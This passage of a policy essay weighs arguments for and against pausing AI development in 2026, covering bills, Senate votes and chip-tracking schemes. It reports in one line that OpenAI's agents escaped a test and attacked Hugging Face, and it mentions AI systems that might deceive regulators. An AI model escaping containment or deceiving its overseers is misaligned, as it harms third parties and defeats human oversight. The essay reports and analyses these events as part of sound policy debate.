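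Belrose's two claims also partly offset each other in an estimate of the danger, because the less likely one thinks a worldwide pause is, the less reason there is to fear the tyranny that would follow it. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a worldwide pause, and a one-in-five chance that such a pause would produce global tyranny, the combined risk is 1 per cent. That would still be a serious risk, but campaigners for a pause would be responsible only for whatever part of it they added.

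### A pause in one country

Even a government that pauses alone, without a world authority, may restrict its own citizens. Belrose expects illegal laboratories to form inside the pausing countries and rent computing power abroad. Researchers could also work remotely for foreign companies. To close these gaps, officials would have to monitor some people's use of foreign computers. Belrose also expects officials to vet safety research, which would require them to decide which experiments researchers could run.

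Some opponents object to this power no matter who holds it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a record of an informal online conversation, describes two of them as believing that a pause is wrong because it gives governments and committees more control. Their objection is as much a political principle as a prediction, and the conversation offers little evidence about the effects of that control.

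The loss of liberty under a pause would depend on what the law restricted. Hardly anyone outside an AI company would notice a requirement to register its chips and admit inspectors to its data centre. Limits on what researchers could publish would cause a serious loss immediately, and in the United States they would probably face a constitutional challenge. A pause of a year or two could rely on controlling hardware, but a government that meant to maintain one for twenty years would be under far more pressure to control research as well.

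Belrose does not expect a partial pause to last that long. She predicts that pressure to lift it would mount as other countries caught up, and that governments would then lift it too quickly. Barnett has nearly the opposite worry, that governments would keep renewing it. Both predictions can't hold for the same pause, but they could hold for different ones. Rivals might force a national pause to end, while a worldwide pause might persist because there would be no rivals.

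### Heninger's reply: stagnation without dystopia

Jeffrey Heninger, who had studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, answered Barnett and Belrose in October 2023 with the example of American nuclear power. No plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. According to Heninger, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense, and the rest of society carried on. He suggested that someone told in 1978 about the coming halt would probably have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state would cause it.

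He thinks the same could happen to AI. Innovation in most industries happens in one or a few cities, and these clusters are hard to build. When regulation destroys one, it usually does not reappear in another country. Places that ignore international norms also tend to lack the capital, education and rule of law that attract innovators. Copying a technology is much easier once someone else has shown that it works, so governments may find it easier to prevent an invention than to stop it spreading.

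Barnett's argument that a pause would lead to a police state depends on training methods continuing to improve quickly, but Heninger expects their improvement to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Enforcement would also be easier because only a few companies can do some of the steps in making advanced chips. Heninger grants that AI researchers can work remotely and that anyone can copy a finished system as software, but he replies that governments can apply the law based on where researchers live as well as where the work happens, and that American law already reaches far abroad.

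His reply is persuasive about the next few decades but much less so beyond them. By his own account, most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years, which makes it a rough guide to the next century at best and of little use for the next millennium. In his cases, the technology also stayed expensive or had substitutes, as nuclear power did in coal and gas. Once somebody trained a dangerous system, the advantage he sees in preventing invention would be gone. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which he lists as a difficulty for his view, shows that a state can sign a ban and continue the banned work.

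Heninger's argument weakens the claim that a pause would become oppressive, but it also gives supporters of a temporary pause more reason to worry that it would become permanent. If ordinary regulation can stop an industry for 45 years without a police state, a pause on AI could last for generations without anyone having to defend an obviously tyrannical regime.

Heninger worries less about a permanent pause than most opponents do, because he expects people to keep making progress in other fields. Astral Codex Ten put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but the chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50 per cent. Heninger thinks none of the dangers behind the second figure comes close to a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Anyone who accepts Astral Codex Ten's estimates has reason to fear even a mild pause if it were permanent.

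### Would anyone start again?

Grace doubts that a pause would become permanent. She compares people with this worry to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. In her view, they treat present society as more capable of acting than future societies, and accept huge downsides so that present society makes the decision. *bostrom goes unheard*, an article about Bostrom's views on AI, similarly argues that people would have a thousand years to correct the mistake of delaying too long, whereas a failure to align powerful AI could kill everyone and leave nobody to correct it.

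Wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that restarting would be hard because investment depends on momentum. In wolajacy's view, recent progress has come from improving chips and rapidly growing investment. A pause would frighten markets and probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, after which only improving chips would drive progress.

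That could well delay a restart by years, but it is a weaker reason to expect no restart at all. If chips kept improving at the old rate, a given amount of computation would be 16 times cheaper after ten years, so investors would have to risk much less money. Barnett's argument about enforcement supports Grace's here, because the falling costs that make a pause hard to police also make AI development easy to resume. However, a pause that also stopped chip progress, as one that converted the factories might, would be easier to enforce and slower to undo.

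Grace's point that people would remember a valuable technology does not address Barnett's concern either. Nobody has forgotten how to build nuclear power plants. Barnett fears that people would know what they were missing and still be unable to change the rules, or would come to prefer life without AI. He suggests that over centuries, people living under a stable world government might see stagnation as natural, though he does not find this especially plausible.

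### Who could lift a pause

Most of this disagreement is about who has to act for a pause to end. In Barnett's account, officials must approve a restart but can never get the proof that would protect them from blame. In Grace's, society wants the benefits of AI and has the power to claim them. Belrose expects foreign competition to end national pauses. Heninger thinks an institution lasts only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, so any generation could abolish it.

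Whether Barnett's picture or Grace's is more accurate depends partly on how the law is written. If Congress passed a pause with no end date, either the House or the Senate could keep it in place by not voting to repeal it. A president could also veto a repeal, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. With a sunset clause, the pause would expire unless its supporters got a renewal through both chambers and past the president. Fithian and Holliday propose a pause between the United States and China that either country could leave if it couldn't verify that the other was still pausing. That makes the agreement fragile, but also hard to turn into a permanent ban against either government's will.

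All of these ways of ending a pause depend on governments still being accountable. Under a global police state, later generations might want AI and have no way to get it, and Grace's reply would fail. By Barnett's own reasoning, though, such a state would become necessary only after a pause had lasted for decades and training had become cheap. Until then, voters and governments would have many chances to decide that the pause was no longer worth enforcing.

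## The case that politics would produce the wrong kind of pause

Even a pause that ended on time could be the wrong kind. About a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre bill in March 2026, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argued that the pause Congress would actually pass would leave the world less safe. He focused on safety because he was writing for people who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe and can accept that a pause would be expensive.

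### From a coalition to a law

People support a pause for very different reasons. Some fear for their jobs or their electricity bills, some object to the wealth of technology companies, and some fear extinction. Leicht calls the alliance a horseshoe because it joins the populist left to the populist right. For example, Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the March bill. Leicht points out that earlier ideas popular with both Sanders and Hawley, such as capping interest on credit cards, had little success in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Much the same coalition has worked well against federal attempts to override state AI laws, but that only required its members to agree on what to stop.

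If an accident gave the coalition enough votes for a pause, its members would have to bargain over the details. Leicht expects safety advocates to lose, because nearly every other group has more voters and lobbyists. Congress might leave out a ban on exporting chips. It might also restrict the release of new models while letting companies build and use them internally.

Politicians would also want a success to campaign on before the presidential primaries, and negotiating a treaty takes much longer than passing a domestic law. Leicht doesn't think that sponsors with a majority ready to vote would wait for a treaty. They would pass the domestic law and promise to deal with other countries later.

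Leicht argues that a pause by the United States alone would be worse than no pause. Computing power, money and researchers would move elsewhere, and AI development would continue there, perhaps beyond the reach of any democracy. A treaty could prevent this only if every country able to host the industry joined, and he thinks the United States lacks the influence to bring them all in quickly. He also thinks the world has been lucky so far that several private companies share the lead, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a shortage of computing power has kept progress fairly gradual. An industry that regrouped after a pause might have none of these advantages.

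*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that Leicht implicitly treats a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures. That criticism is fair for short pauses, because after a year the same companies would still own the same data centres and buy chips from the same suppliers. Leicht's worry makes more sense for a pause of five or ten years, which would give other countries time to build their own AI industries.

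### The data-centre moratorium bill

Leicht's main example is the March bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. As published by the Office of Bernie Sanders, it would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way, but would not stop anyone from training a model. A site counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the equipment to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers.

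The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met eight conditions, and one of those laws would also have to expressly lift the moratorium.

| Subject | What the later laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | Federal review and approval before release |
| The economy | Policies to prevent AI from displacing workers |
| | A share of AI companies' wealth for the public |
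| Data centres built afterwards | No increase in consumers' energy bills |
| | No harm to the climate or the environment |
| | A right for local communities to refuse them |
| | No government subsidies |
| | Union jobs with strong labour standards |

Approval before release is the only condition that concerns the safety of AI systems, and it would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. The Secretary of Energy would also have to report every quarter on eleven aspects of each data centre, including its water use, noise and wages, but not on the models that companies train there. These terms fit Leicht's view of which members of the coalition are strongest, though Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had not yet had to bargain with anyone when they wrote them.

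No law could guarantee everything on the list. Almost any data centre, for example, would do some harm to the environment. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could pass weaker laws and declare the conditions met, or repeal the moratorium without meeting them. The conditions would still give legislators who opposed lifting the moratorium a reason to say that the work was unfinished.

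The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to any country without comparable laws. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* cites this ban to dispute the prediction that a pause law would lack export controls. Leicht knew about the ban but thought it inadequate, because supply chains can move and other countries already have plenty of chips. Few governments have comparable laws on sharing AI wealth or on union jobs in data centres, so the ban would probably cover most American allies at first. That would slow the move abroad for a while, but it would also give those allies a strong reason to find chips that the United States does not control.

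The bill attracted little support in its first months. Sanders was its only Senate sponsor when he introduced it, according to Steidler's *Why Democrats Will Shun the Sanders Ocasio-Cortez Data Center Bill*. The House version followed on 24 June with nine cosponsors, listed in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

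### Whether a flawed pause is better than none

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote about imperfect pauses in 2023 and was less pessimistic about them. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately, and the pause would cover new investment, chip production and better training methods as well as large training runs. But he worried that campaigning for this might produce only a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs alone, which could end in the sudden leap Barnett also feared.

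Karnofsky then sketched two partial pauses. In the first, Congress bans training runs above the level of the best existing models, with broad public support, implicitly intending to keep the ban until scientists have a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, no progress yet on enforcement abroad, and no limits on chips or training methods. In the second, a president imposes the pause by executive orders that the other party will probably overturn, enforcement is patchy, and chips and methods keep improving. Karnofsky thought this pause would be bad, but he had little confidence in either judgment.

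Both pauses would be weakly enforced and would leave chips and methods alone, so they differ mainly in how long they would last and how much support they would have. Karnofsky hoped that a law passed by Congress would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger, thereby making an international agreement easier to reach. Leicht expects the opposite, because politicians who had already claimed victory would have little reason to pursue a treaty.

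Representative Greg Casar's view is closer to Karnofsky's. He argues in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* that limits at home would show China the United States is serious about a deal. He adds that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow China too. If he is right about the training, Leicht's fear that development would move abroad is less pressing for the first year or two. No country has tried a domestic pause, so nobody yet knows whether one would help or hinder a treaty.

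Unlike both of Karnofsky's sketches, the data-centre moratorium would limit hardware. But it would let companies train whatever they liked in the data centres they already had, so AI would keep advancing, though probably more slowly. The jump afterwards would be smaller than if companies had spent the time building data centres they were not allowed to use for training.

Supporters of a pause can also answer that Congress can amend a flawed law. Legislators often settle for an imperfect bill. In TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*, Senator Angus King defends an energy bill as "the bill that we can get right now", although he disliked some of its provisions. Anyone who believes in the regulatory ratchet should expect Congress to strengthen a weak pause after the next scare.

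This works well for gaps in domestic law, such as a missing limit on internal use, but less well for a missing treaty. If companies and researchers had already left for a country outside the pause, amending American law would not bring them back. The damage from a bad first version would depend on whether Congress could correct it before the industry moved abroad.

### Bold demands and moderate lawmakers

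Leicht thinks that a pause bill will probably fail but that the attempt will still do harm. A moderate who wants some regulation of AI has to show donors and voters that he isn't against growth, and the easiest way to do that is to condemn the pause. Deseret News (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the idea of a data-centre moratorium "idiocy" in March. His fellow Democrat John Fetterman called it "China First" in a post that Fox News quotes.

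Many campaigners expect the opposite, that a bold demand will make a milder one look reasonable. Political scientists call this a radical flank effect. For example, Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and a comment on the forum post *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* credits such demands with bringing the 2050 target into the mainstream. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that a pause should be on the table even if legislators end up choosing something else. It adds that asking for less does not placate the industry, since even SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, met fierce opposition and failed.

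Leicht doubts that this applies to AI. A radical flank helps moderates who share its aims, and in March he could find no moderates proposing a gentler pause. He also thinks a diluted pause is worse than a diluted climate law, because any cut in emissions helps a little, while a pause without a treaty could make AI more dangerous. Moderates who borrowed from the campaign would probably take the popular language about jobs and leave out the danger of catastrophe. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* offers some support for his view. It describes a climate movement united by the goal of slowing global heating, but finds little in common between Hollywood writers on strike over AI, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence.

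The British example is weak evidence on its own, because Britain might have adopted the 2050 target without Extinction Rebellion. In his reply, Leicht assumes that moderates influenced by the campaign would pass a weaker pause, but they might pass something else, such as compulsory audits, which would give companies far less reason to move abroad than a ban on training would.

A small effect on moderates could decide whether a campaign for a pause is worth running, because failure is so likely. Suppose the campaign has a 2 per cent chance of winning a pause backed by a treaty, which would add 100 units of safety. It has an 8 per cent chance of producing a pause in the United States alone, which would reduce safety by 20 units, and otherwise it fails. If failure reduces safety by one unit because it hardens moderates against regulation, the campaign does harm on average (0.02 × 100 − 0.08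 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5). If failure instead adds one unit because it makes moderates bolder, the average is +1.3. The numbers are invented, but they show why Leicht and his critics argue so much about the after-effects of a failed bill.

### Leicht's alternative

Leicht proposes a slower plan in three steps:

1. American states, Congress and international bodies require transparency and safety reporting from AI companies and protect whistleblowers. Governments hire people who can make use of the information.
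2. Governments foster a closely supervised market of independent assessors, who check whether companies keep their promises.
3. Once the assessors have found what is still going wrong, governments write narrow rules to fix it.

He thinks this could be working within months to years. The plan fits his belief that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to justify drastic action, but it depends on having time to learn. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years would find the third step much too late.

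The second step has its own difficulty, because companies and politicians have to trust the assessors. Anthropic has suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as a possible outside evaluator. Olson reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) that sceptics object to METR's many financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Many other safety organisations employ former Anthropic or OpenAI staff.

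### The bills and votes of 2026

Leicht was right that a pause would not pass quickly. The data-centre moratorium has not advanced, and the Sanders-Casar bill is in committee in both chambers, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The newer bill does restrict training and unreleased systems, so safety advocates have already won details that Leicht expected them to lose. But they won them from two sympathetic sponsors. Leicht was predicting what would survive the search for 60 Senate votes, and neither bill has reached that stage.

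The Senate's votes on data centres are a better test, because senators did have to bargain over them. In September, Republicans brought forward a modest bill, already passed by the House 417 to 3, that asked utility regulators to consider charging large customers for the grid upgrades they need. It got 57 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, after Democrats complained that it was too weak (Associated Press, 2026, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate*). In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a much broader energy bill, with Elizabeth Warren among those opposed (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). It later passed the bill 62 to 33.

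That bill would make data centres above 20 megawatts, the same threshold as in the moratorium bill, pay more of their grid costs, and would speed up the approval of energy projects. Republicans blocked a vote on Senator Ron Wyden's amendment to ban data centres on public land, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers*. Of the eight conditions in the moratorium bill, the Senate has clearly acted only on the one about household energy costs, and it did so in a bill meant to get energy projects built faster, much as Leicht would have predicted. Voters were more willing than senators to limit construction. About six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limiting the number of new data centres.

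Leicht's forecast about moderates looks worse. By September some of them were proposing something close to a conditional pause. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Politicians were also still discussing catastrophic risk. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, the Republican Ted Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on it.

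Warner's behaviour fits both sides of the argument. In September he told Reuters that he was not "a doomer" and that talk of human extinction was "over the top" (*'I'm not a doomer'*), which is the distancing Leicht predicted. But he also wanted Congress to set safety standards by the end of the year. He tried to get the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before companies release new models, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. Six months after dismissing the moratorium, he was asking for something similar to its safety condition. A Republican objection blocked his bill, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

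Legislators from both parties introduced a number of bills after the July attack on Hugging Face, and the campaign for a pause probably deserves little of the credit for them. Leicht can't easily blame the campaign for the lack of a safety law, either. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks had stalled by the end of September, but Reuters found many Republicans following Trump's lead against regulation, and Olson stresses distrust of the AI companies. The leading proposals in December, according to AP, included independent evaluation, compulsory incident reporting and transparency rules, which are much of what Leicht wants from his first two steps.

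Some of those proposals have become stricter since the November elections. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators in January. Even if all of them backed a pause, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes and eleven to override a veto, and one of the Democrats, Fetterman, has already rejected the idea. The hasty domestic law that Leicht fears is therefore unlikely while Trump is president. A successor who wanted a pause but still lacked 60 votes might try to impose one by executive order, and Karnofsky thought a pause imposed that way would do harm.

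## The case that a pause would allow better rules

Phil Aroneanu wants a pause to give Congress more time. Supporters also expect a pause to push governments to build the inspection systems that strict rules depend on, give officials practice, and make companies more willing to accept oversight. Some of these benefits require companies to stop development, while others require only that a government be able to stop them, even if it never does.

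### Time to write the rules

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out nine months later. By then companies had released models that reasoned through problems in steps, and agents that could book reservations and order groceries. The evidence that AI might help novices make biological weapons had grown in the three months between the report's draft and final version. A law written at the time of the veto would not have accounted for much of this.

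Congress has been slower than California to act on AI. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess, due at the end of that week, until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. A legislature that rushes to pass rules within days, after years of waiting, is unlikely to write them carefully.

Legislators who act early may adopt useless measures, but those who wait for better evidence may act too late. A pause would make this choice easier, because researchers could keep gathering evidence while the systems stayed much the same. The choice matters because early decisions can last. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose designers had a small, trusted community in mind. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, infected between 5 and 10 per cent of all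 connected machines within a day. Engineers had known about such weaknesses for years, but the network kept most of them as it grew. Bommasani and colleagues do not call for a pause, but conclude that governments should act while they still can, mainly by making companies disclose more.

Compute thresholds go out of date especially fast. The Sanders-Casar bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. (Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not the Matthew Barnett who took part in the 2023 debate.) If Congress took two years to pass the bill, a developer could by then match today's 10²⁵-operation systems using about 10²⁴ operations on the slowest estimate, or 3 × 10²¹ on the fastest,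 and the law would not cover the new system.

A pause on large training runs would only partly solve this problem, because researchers could still find better methods using small experiments. The bill addresses it more directly by letting the head of a new department adjust the threshold every year. The European Commission has a similar power under the EU's AI Act, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Legislators can therefore keep some rules current without a pause.

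The argument that a pause would give legislators time to write better rules also assumes that they lack time rather than agreement. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the uncertainty about which AI laws will pass and when to divided government. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. A pause would settle neither dispute, and it might prolong both because members would feel less pressure to compromise once the immediate danger had receded.

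How much time is needed depends on what people want to do with it. Congress could probably write a decent reporting law in a year. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky wanted many more preparations. He thought AI companies might need years to secure their systems against theft. He also thought nobody could say when researchers would learn to control advanced AI, so even decades might not be enough.

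Governments gain this time only if companies stop or at least slow down. AI would keep advancing if a government had the power to stop it but did not use that power. Having the power could still help after an accident, because the government could suspend the system at fault and take a year to write the permanent law, instead of trying to do both in the same week.

### A pause until a regulator exists

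Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought six extra months would achieve little politically unless somebody had a plan for using them. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim proposed pausing only until governments had set up his FDA-style agency. Under his plan, governments would restrict chip exports only to countries that neither cooperated with the agency nor created their own.

Alexander expected the agency to block good systems along with bad ones, as he thinks regulators usually do. His examples include nuclear power, medicine and housing. Most American medicines are safe and work fairly well, but by his account approval is so expensive that few new ones appear, and hundreds of thousands of people die because of the delays. San Francisco's officials approve hardly any new housing, and homes there cost millions of dollars, but badly built new houses are not a widespread problem.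 If AI regulators behaved the same way, they would slow progress enormously or stop it, and the systems they did approve would be safe. A supporter and a critic of a pause could both expect this and still disagree about whether it was an improvement, depending on how dangerous they thought AI was.

Regulators can also be too lenient. Bommasani and colleagues note that doctors had good evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but they paid for public statements stressing the uncertainty. The federal government did not act until 1966, when it required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied against anything stronger. AI companies also know far more about their products than any official does, so an agency that relied on what they chose to disclose might approve dangerous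 systems.

Alexander grants that an agency would be worse than a total stop if AI systems could deceive the agency or were too dangerous to test. The danger of testing seemed more speculative in 2023 than it does now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. An agency would need facilities much more secure than OpenAI's were, and building them could take longer than passing the law.

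A pause that ended in regulation might last longer than a ban would. Alexander observes that many industries stay heavily regulated for decades and only a few libertarians complain. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, objected that he had taken the distinction between a pause and a regulatory pause from her opponents. She wrote to him that most campaigners want a long pause that gives both safety research and regulation a chance to succeed, and that keeps people alive if neither does.

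Manheim's plan can work only if governments can build a competent agency before the pause collapses, and if testing reveals most of the dangerous systems. Whether companies have to stop in the meantime depends on how near the danger is. If it is ten years away, a government can recruit examiners and draft rules while development continues. If a company might train a catastrophic system next year, the agency would be ready too late without a pause. Alexander was willing to consider a pause. He did not entirely trust the government to handle it well, but he wanted to see what the government came up with before rejecting the idea.

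### The machinery of a pause

An agency can't enforce a limit on training unless it knows where AI chips are and what their owners are doing with them. Peter Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI as it needs to halt it. In the system he describes, governments would ban training above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went only there. Rival countries would check one another's compliance. A government that only wanted companies to use certain safety techniques in their largest training runs would also need much of this, because it would have to know about those runs.

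Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, call such a system a "Compute Pause Button" and describe its parts. Some would be built into the chips or the data centres:

| Device | How it would work | Time needed, as estimated in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops after a set amount of computation until its owner obtains a new licence | Within a year, by updating existing chips | Skilled attackers might forge licences |
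| Limits on networking | Only a limited number of chips can work together at high speed | Less than a year | Newer training methods need far less communication between chips |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a trained model, which nobody can then release without a key | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
| Tamper-proof caps | A sealed processor counts a chip's operations and shuts it down at the limit | Several years | A developer can split one large run into many small ones |

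Governments would also have to trace chips and their users. Manufacturers would register each chip, and cloud companies would verify the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power, as banks do with their customers. Finally, governments would need legal powers over production and exports. Al Ramiah and colleagues think the system would probably collapse if any one of these parts were missing. The devices that could be introduced soonest are among the easiest to evade, so a pause in the next year or two would depend heavily on inspectors and paperwork.

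Governments have started work on some of the parts without a pause. The US Commerce Department has proposed that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers, because of the risk of cyberattacks. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress from both parties want stricter controls on chip exports in this year's defence bill.

Peter Barnett worries that governments could lose the chance to build the rest. Chips might spread to too many places to track. Training methods might improve until a dangerous system needed only a small, unmonitored cluster. A company might train such a system before anyone stopped it, or politics might make restraint impossible, for example because people had come to depend on AI. A government could reverse some of these changes, for example by persuading a rival to accept inspectors after an initial refusal, as the United States and the Soviet Union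 eventually did with nuclear weapons, but it could not undo the discovery of a better training method.

A government also cannot easily undo the creation of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the best openly available models fit in about a terabyte of storage. A country that deleted its copy could not prove to its rivals that no others existed. Barnett thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, and therefore wants governments to act early.

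For now, however, he wants them to track chips, keep chip manufacture concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring devices, require companies to report on capabilities and incidents, and talk to China. None of this requires a pause, since companies could keep training in the meantime. More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories asked for something similar in the summer of 2026. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), they called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier", which governments could build before deciding whether to use it. A pause would be necessary only if development were moving so fast that a company might train a catastrophic model before these measures were ready.

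It is less clear how much this machinery would improve ordinary regulation. Barnett concedes that monitoring training runs may be of little direct use to a government that relies on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety. Much of what Congress was discussing in December was regulation of this kind. He also thinks that a pause of more than a few months would need restrictions on AI research, which milder regulation could work without. People who want strict limits on training therefore have a good reason to build the shared infrastructure, but people who only want audits and incident reports have a weak one.

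### Practice and backlash

Officials with the right machinery might still not know how to use it. Some people who want a pause as soon as possible argue that a first pause would make later ones much easier. They think it would be reckless to attempt something so important for the first time in an emergency, when AI would keep advancing during the time it took to stop. A first pause would leave behind trained staff and working procedures. It would also show the public that governments can control a technology, which many people who dislike AI doubt.

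Critics of this argument point to Covid. Governments learned a great deal from the pandemic, but many people came to resent the restrictions, and opponents have since had years to organise. A government might not be able to impose the same measures again. Supporters of a pause reply that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice if a few companies stopped training new models. They are probably right about the daily inconvenience, but a pause could cause share prices to fall, which many people would notice.

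The pandemic response also had a clear success in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped deliver several vaccines within a year. Development normally takes five to ten years. Al Ramiah and colleagues attribute the speed partly to officials using existing agencies and paying companies to start manufacturing before approval. They add that almost everyone wanted a vaccine, which made cooperation much easier than it would be for AI. Covid therefore suggests that practice improves technical skill more reliably than it improves public consent.

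A pause that came too early could be especially damaging. If no disaster had seemed imminent and China had caught up in the meantime, voters might conclude that pausing had been a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government with no practice has a 30 per cent chance of stopping development in time during a real emergency. A first pause seen as a success raises this to 50 per cent, while one seen as a failure lowers it to 15 per cent. The first pause then helps on average only if it has more than about a 43 per cent chance of being seen as a success. In reality, people might never agree on whether a pause had succeeded, because no one can observe the accident it prevented.

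Governments could get some of the practice without a general pause. Two countries could run a joint exercise in which each disconnected one data centre for a week and let the other's inspectors confirm it. Regulators could test whether a chip stops working when its licence expires. Exercises like these would teach officials which definitions companies can evade and which records they need to see, which they could also use in ordinary regulation. But only a real pause would show whether the public would support one that lasted a year and cost investors a lot of money.

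### What companies would accept in order to resume

A pause could also change what AI companies want from legislators. Suppose a new model would earn a company $10 billion, and a safety rule would cost it $3 billion. While the company is free to train, it does best without the rule and could sensibly spend up to $3 billion to block it. During a pause that lasts until the rule is in force, the company earns $7 billion with the rule and nothing without it, so it has a reason to lobby for the rule.

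Under the Sanders-Casar bill, according to The Standard, developers could not train or modify the systems it covers until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Industries often prefer their regulators to be short of money and staff, but AI companies would therefore want this department to hire quickly. They would also care a lot about whom it hired.

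A law that paused AI development at every company would remove another reason for companies to resist rules. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier. For the same reason, a company might refuse a burdensome safety rule that its rivals could ignore. If every company had to follow the rule before resuming development, none would fall behind by accepting it.

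But companies could also try to get the pause lifted without any rules. Waiting would be expensive because of what they have committed to spend on computing power, so they would look for the cheapest way out. The side that can wait longer will usually get better terms, and the government may be impatient too. AP reports that President Trump regards AI as an engine of the stock market, and a president with that view might accept weak rules to get development going again.

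Some companies would be more impatient than others for the pause to end. A market leader with models to sell could hold out for rules that suited it, and if it succeeded, the result could be the rules that critics of regulatory capture expect. The argument works only if companies have no easier way to end the pause than accepting the rules, and if the officials negotiating with them want rules that protect the public.

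A government could get some of this leverage without stopping the whole industry. Under the offline licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a company that broke the safety rules while other companies carried on. They compare such arrangements to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined. Most of these states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology, which they can lose if they cheat. The bargain fails when someone values what is banned more than the reward. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. The threat to withhold a licence would also have to be believable, and an AI company worth a trillion dollars might doubt it, at least until the regulator had carried it out once.

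## How current proposals would end a pause, or slow AI without one

Most of what politicians, researchers and AI companies proposed in the autumn of 2026 is stricter than a licence that a regulator can withhold from a single company. The proposals range from a ten-year halt to a wait of two or three months. If the design of a pause decides what regulation follows, the most important detail is probably whether the restriction continues or lapses when legislatures and agencies fail to act, as they often do.

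### The Sanders-Casar bill

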